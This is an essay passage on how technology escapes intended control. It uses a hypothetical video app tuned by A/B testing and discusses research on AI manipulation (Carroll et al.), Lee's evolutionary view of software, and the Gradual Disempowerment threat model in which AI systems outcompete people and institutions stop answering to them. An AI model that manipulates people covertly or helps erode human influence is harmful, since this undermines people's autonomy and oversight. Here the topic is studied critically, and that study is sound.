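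The fact that a device controls people is poor evidence that its builder meant it to. Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads, claimed that Moses had overpasses built low to keep buses, and the poorer people who rode them, away from Long Island's beaches. According to *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, later work discredited the claim, although Moses's prejudices are not in doubt. A bus that doesn't fit under a bridge has to turn back whether or not the builder intended it.

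### Four separate questions about manipulation

Many people would call the app manipulative, and manipulation usually implies intent. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) divides manipulation into four parts that an observer can examine separately.

| Axis | Question | The video app |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Would changing people raise the system's score? | Yes, longer sessions bring more videos started |
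| Intent | Does the system reason or plan about how its behaviour serves its objective? | Disputed |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of how it is trying to change them? | Mostly, since few viewers know about the tests |
| Harm | Are people worse off than they would have been? | Unknown |

A system may have such an incentive and never act on it, so Carroll and colleagues use intent to distinguish the systems that reliably act on it. They stress that this is not a claim about a machine's mind.

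Even in this thin sense, intent is hard to establish. Carroll and colleagues describe Hal Ashton's definition, modelled on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The video company's procedure has alternatives and benefits from longer sessions. But it records only which videos are started and foresees nothing, so it does not intend longer sessions.

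Another approach gives the opposite answer. Zachary Kenton and colleagues define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if a system adapts in ways that maintain its influence over a person, its behaviour looks like the product of planning. The company's procedure adapts in this way when viewers start using timers, but it only compares two numbers every two weeks and has never planned anything. This suggests that seeing a system adapt is not enough to tell planning from trial and error.

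Researchers can assess the remaining axes without settling this. They can work out the incentive from what the system is scored on and how people affect the score. For covertness, they can ask people what they think the system is doing, though people may be wrong and the question may give them the idea. To measure harm, they can keep some viewers on the original version for a year, then ask them and the other viewers how they sleep and whether they wish they had watched less. This is better than comparing each viewer with herself a year earlier, which would count every change as harm even though people change anyway.

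### Selection without a designer

The video company's designers might at least seem to have known what they were doing with each change. They need not have. Suppose they make changes at random, and each is equally likely to raise or lower the number of videos started by 2 per cent. If the company kept every change, the ups and downs would on average cancel out. It keeps only the improvements, so it gains 2 per cent in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, an average of 1 per cent a round. Over twenty rounds the expected growth is

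1.01²⁰ = 1.22, or 22 per cent.

The designers only produced different versions, and the rule for keeping changes determined how the product developed. One winning version may have hidden the clock at the top of the screen, another may have started the next video before the last one finished, and a third may simply have loaded faster. The company recorded the same 2 per cent gain for all three. It can adopt a version without asking why it won, so it treats an improvement the same way as a trick that keeps people up late.

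Selecting for differences this small requires a large audience. If the standard deviation of videos started per viewer is about equal to the mean, a test needs roughly 40,000 viewers on each version to detect a 2 per cent difference reliably. With fewer viewers, some of the winning versions will be flukes, and the real growth will be smaller than the recorded gains. A service with millions of viewers can easily run such tests.

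The viewers take part in this selection too, because their clicks decide which version survives. Cristianini and Scantamburlo call arrangements like this *social machines*, in which people perform some of the steps, often without knowing it. Their example is an online game in which two strangers try to guess each other's words for a picture, and label images as they try to win. The game's designers wanted the labels, whereas neither the video company's designers nor its viewers wanted longer sessions.

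The company did intend something, since somebody chose to count videos started. It is like a breeder who knows no genetics but selects cows for milk yield, and who may also get cows with bad feet. Although she didn't intend the bad feet, she chose to select for yield, and she could start selecting for healthy feet at any time.

### Lee's claim that we never had control

Edward Lee, an engineer who has written software for 40 years, thinks nearly all technology develops this way. In *Are We Losing Control?* (Lee, 2021), he rejects "digital creationism", his term for the belief that every feature of a technology results from a deliberate human decision. He quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copy the boats that come back, and bad ones sink before anyone can copy them, so "it is the sea herself who fashions the boats". Lee argues that software engineers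 supply the mutations, but that their tools and users do more to determine what survives than the engineers' decisions do. Software also changes its users, as Facebook does, and they then change the software.

In *Are We In Control?* (2024), Lee answers no, because "we never had control". According to the abstract, even if engineers made every deliberate design decision ethically, this would give little assurance against bad outcomes. The video app example supports this view, because each of the app's twenty changes could look harmless to the person who approved it.

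Lee's larger claim is less convincing. The sea has no preferences among boats and cannot change what it selects for, whereas a company can choose to count something else. He also tells readers not to give up, since gentle nudges can turn even a supertanker. But someone who watches a ship's course and keeps nudging it towards a chosen heading is controlling it, by any definition considered so far. Lee seems to mean that we never had complete control, which is true but much less alarming. People have also steered some technologies very well; airlines, manufacturers and regulators, for example, deliberately made flying far safer.

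Lee cites the failure of privacy laws as evidence that regulating companies does not work. He may be right that consent popups have achieved little, but laws designed differently might do better. His own suggestion, to educate and constrain users as well as producers, would be hard to apply to people who do not know they are in an experiment.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of selection to whole societies. It argues that firms, governments and culture serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems become cheaper and better at these roles, firms and governments that rely on them will outcompete those that rely on people. Institutions would then have less reason to respond to what people want. Companies that earn more without workers could also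 spend more on shaping laws and opinion.

This process might eventually leave people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a phrase Chin and colleagues quote from the paper. That could happen without any machine seizing power or wanting it. Like the company's fortnightly test, competition keeps whatever performs better, without anyone asking what it does to people.

The argument describes a plausible mechanism, but it is a forecast, and it does not estimate how fast people would lose influence. People would still have votes and property. Pensioners no longer work, yet politicians court them, so people can keep influence without being economically necessary. Kulveit and colleagues expect voting and property rights to weaken too, because the institutions that uphold them would also be changing. States that live on oil revenue and hardly need their citizens' taxes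 offer a partial test. Many are unresponsive to their people, but political scientists disagree about how much of this is due to the oil.

People could also use AI systems to defend their own interests, for example to monitor governments or to organise. Whether that would be enough depends on whether the systems serve their users and whether those users can act together. Competition makes acting together hard, because a firm that holds back alone loses business to its rivals, but governments sometimes restrain a whole industry at once.

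It is also unclear who would lose control. Lee finds absurd the idea that 7.8 billion people collectively control anything. If humanity never had collective control, it cannot lose it, though a particular group of workers or voters can lose influence it once had. Chin and colleagues allow for such losses by treating control as relative to a person or group and to a level. Researchers could measure these losses, for instance by checking whether laws follow voters' opinions less closely than they used to.

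### Who answers for an effect nobody intended

When an automated system does harm that nobody intended, people tend to blame whoever was nearest to the controls. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She named it after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the human operator in her cases absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

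Her examples include the crash of Air France 447 and the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the plant's control panel showed that a valve had received the command to close, but the valve was stuck open. Many accounts nevertheless blamed operator error. The same pattern appeared in Arizona after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

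Elish's cases show that this happens, but not how often. After the 737 MAX crashes, much of the blame did reach Boeing and the FAA. The operators in her cases had also made real mistakes, so the complaint is about how the blame was shared. The video app has no operator. The nearest person is the viewer, who will probably blame her own lack of willpower. Lee partly agrees with her, since he thinks Facebook's users share the blame for its design.

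The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which is mainly about weapons and self-driving cars. They set two conditions for people to remain responsible for a machine that acts without them.

- **Tracking.** The system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
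- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in its design or use has to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

Having someone at the controls does not by itself satisfy either condition. A person who approves every decision without understanding it fails the tracing condition, while an automatic brake that reliably stops for pedestrians may satisfy both. The conditions also direct responsibility away from the person in the crumple zone. In the San Antonio crash, Ford knew its cruise control would not slow for stationary cars at such a high speed, but the owner's manual did not mention this limit, so tracing would lead to Ford more readily than to the driver.

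The video company fails both conditions. It fails tracking because its procedure responds to videos started and would carry on in the same way if longer sessions were keeping viewers from sleeping. It fails tracing because nobody there understands why the winning versions won, so no one is properly placed to answer for them. The standard itself has two problems. It does not settle whose reasons count when the company wants more viewing and the viewer wants to go to bed. It could also let a manager escape responsibility by never learning what the app does.

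### Foresight and neglect in place of intent

Ordinary morality and law often hold people responsible without intent. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that a manipulator need not be aware of intending to manipulate. She need only aim at something and be reckless about how she gets it. That describes a team that wants users to start more videos and will accept any version that makes them do so.

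Neglect requires even less, because a negligent person may not have thought about the danger at all. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that checking session length would take $2,000 of an analyst's time, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of preventing $1 million worth of harm. The expected loss is $50,000, so the company ought to look. This removes the reward for ignorance, because not looking is itself the fault.

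The formula is harder to apply to small effects on many people. If a million people use the app once a day, an extra 6.6 minutes each adds up to 110,000 hours a day. Some viewers would call those hours well spent and others would want them back, so L could be enormous or close to zero. The company can find out only by asking them, ideally with the comparison group described earlier. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for making their systems safe even when they behave unpredictably, and running this comparison seems a modest part of that duty.

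The company's position changes once an analyst reports that sessions have grown by 22 per cent, because its managers can now foresee the effect of their choices. One of Alexander's commenters defends Beer's dictum on these grounds, arguing that anyone who keeps a system running while knowing its results has accepted them as its real purpose. Alexander is right that this stretches the word "purpose", since a city that knows about its buses' exhaust still runs them for transport. But the city must still answer for the exhaust, and managers who read the analyst's report and keep choosing versions as before must likewise answer for the longer sessions, even if they only wanted people to start more videos.
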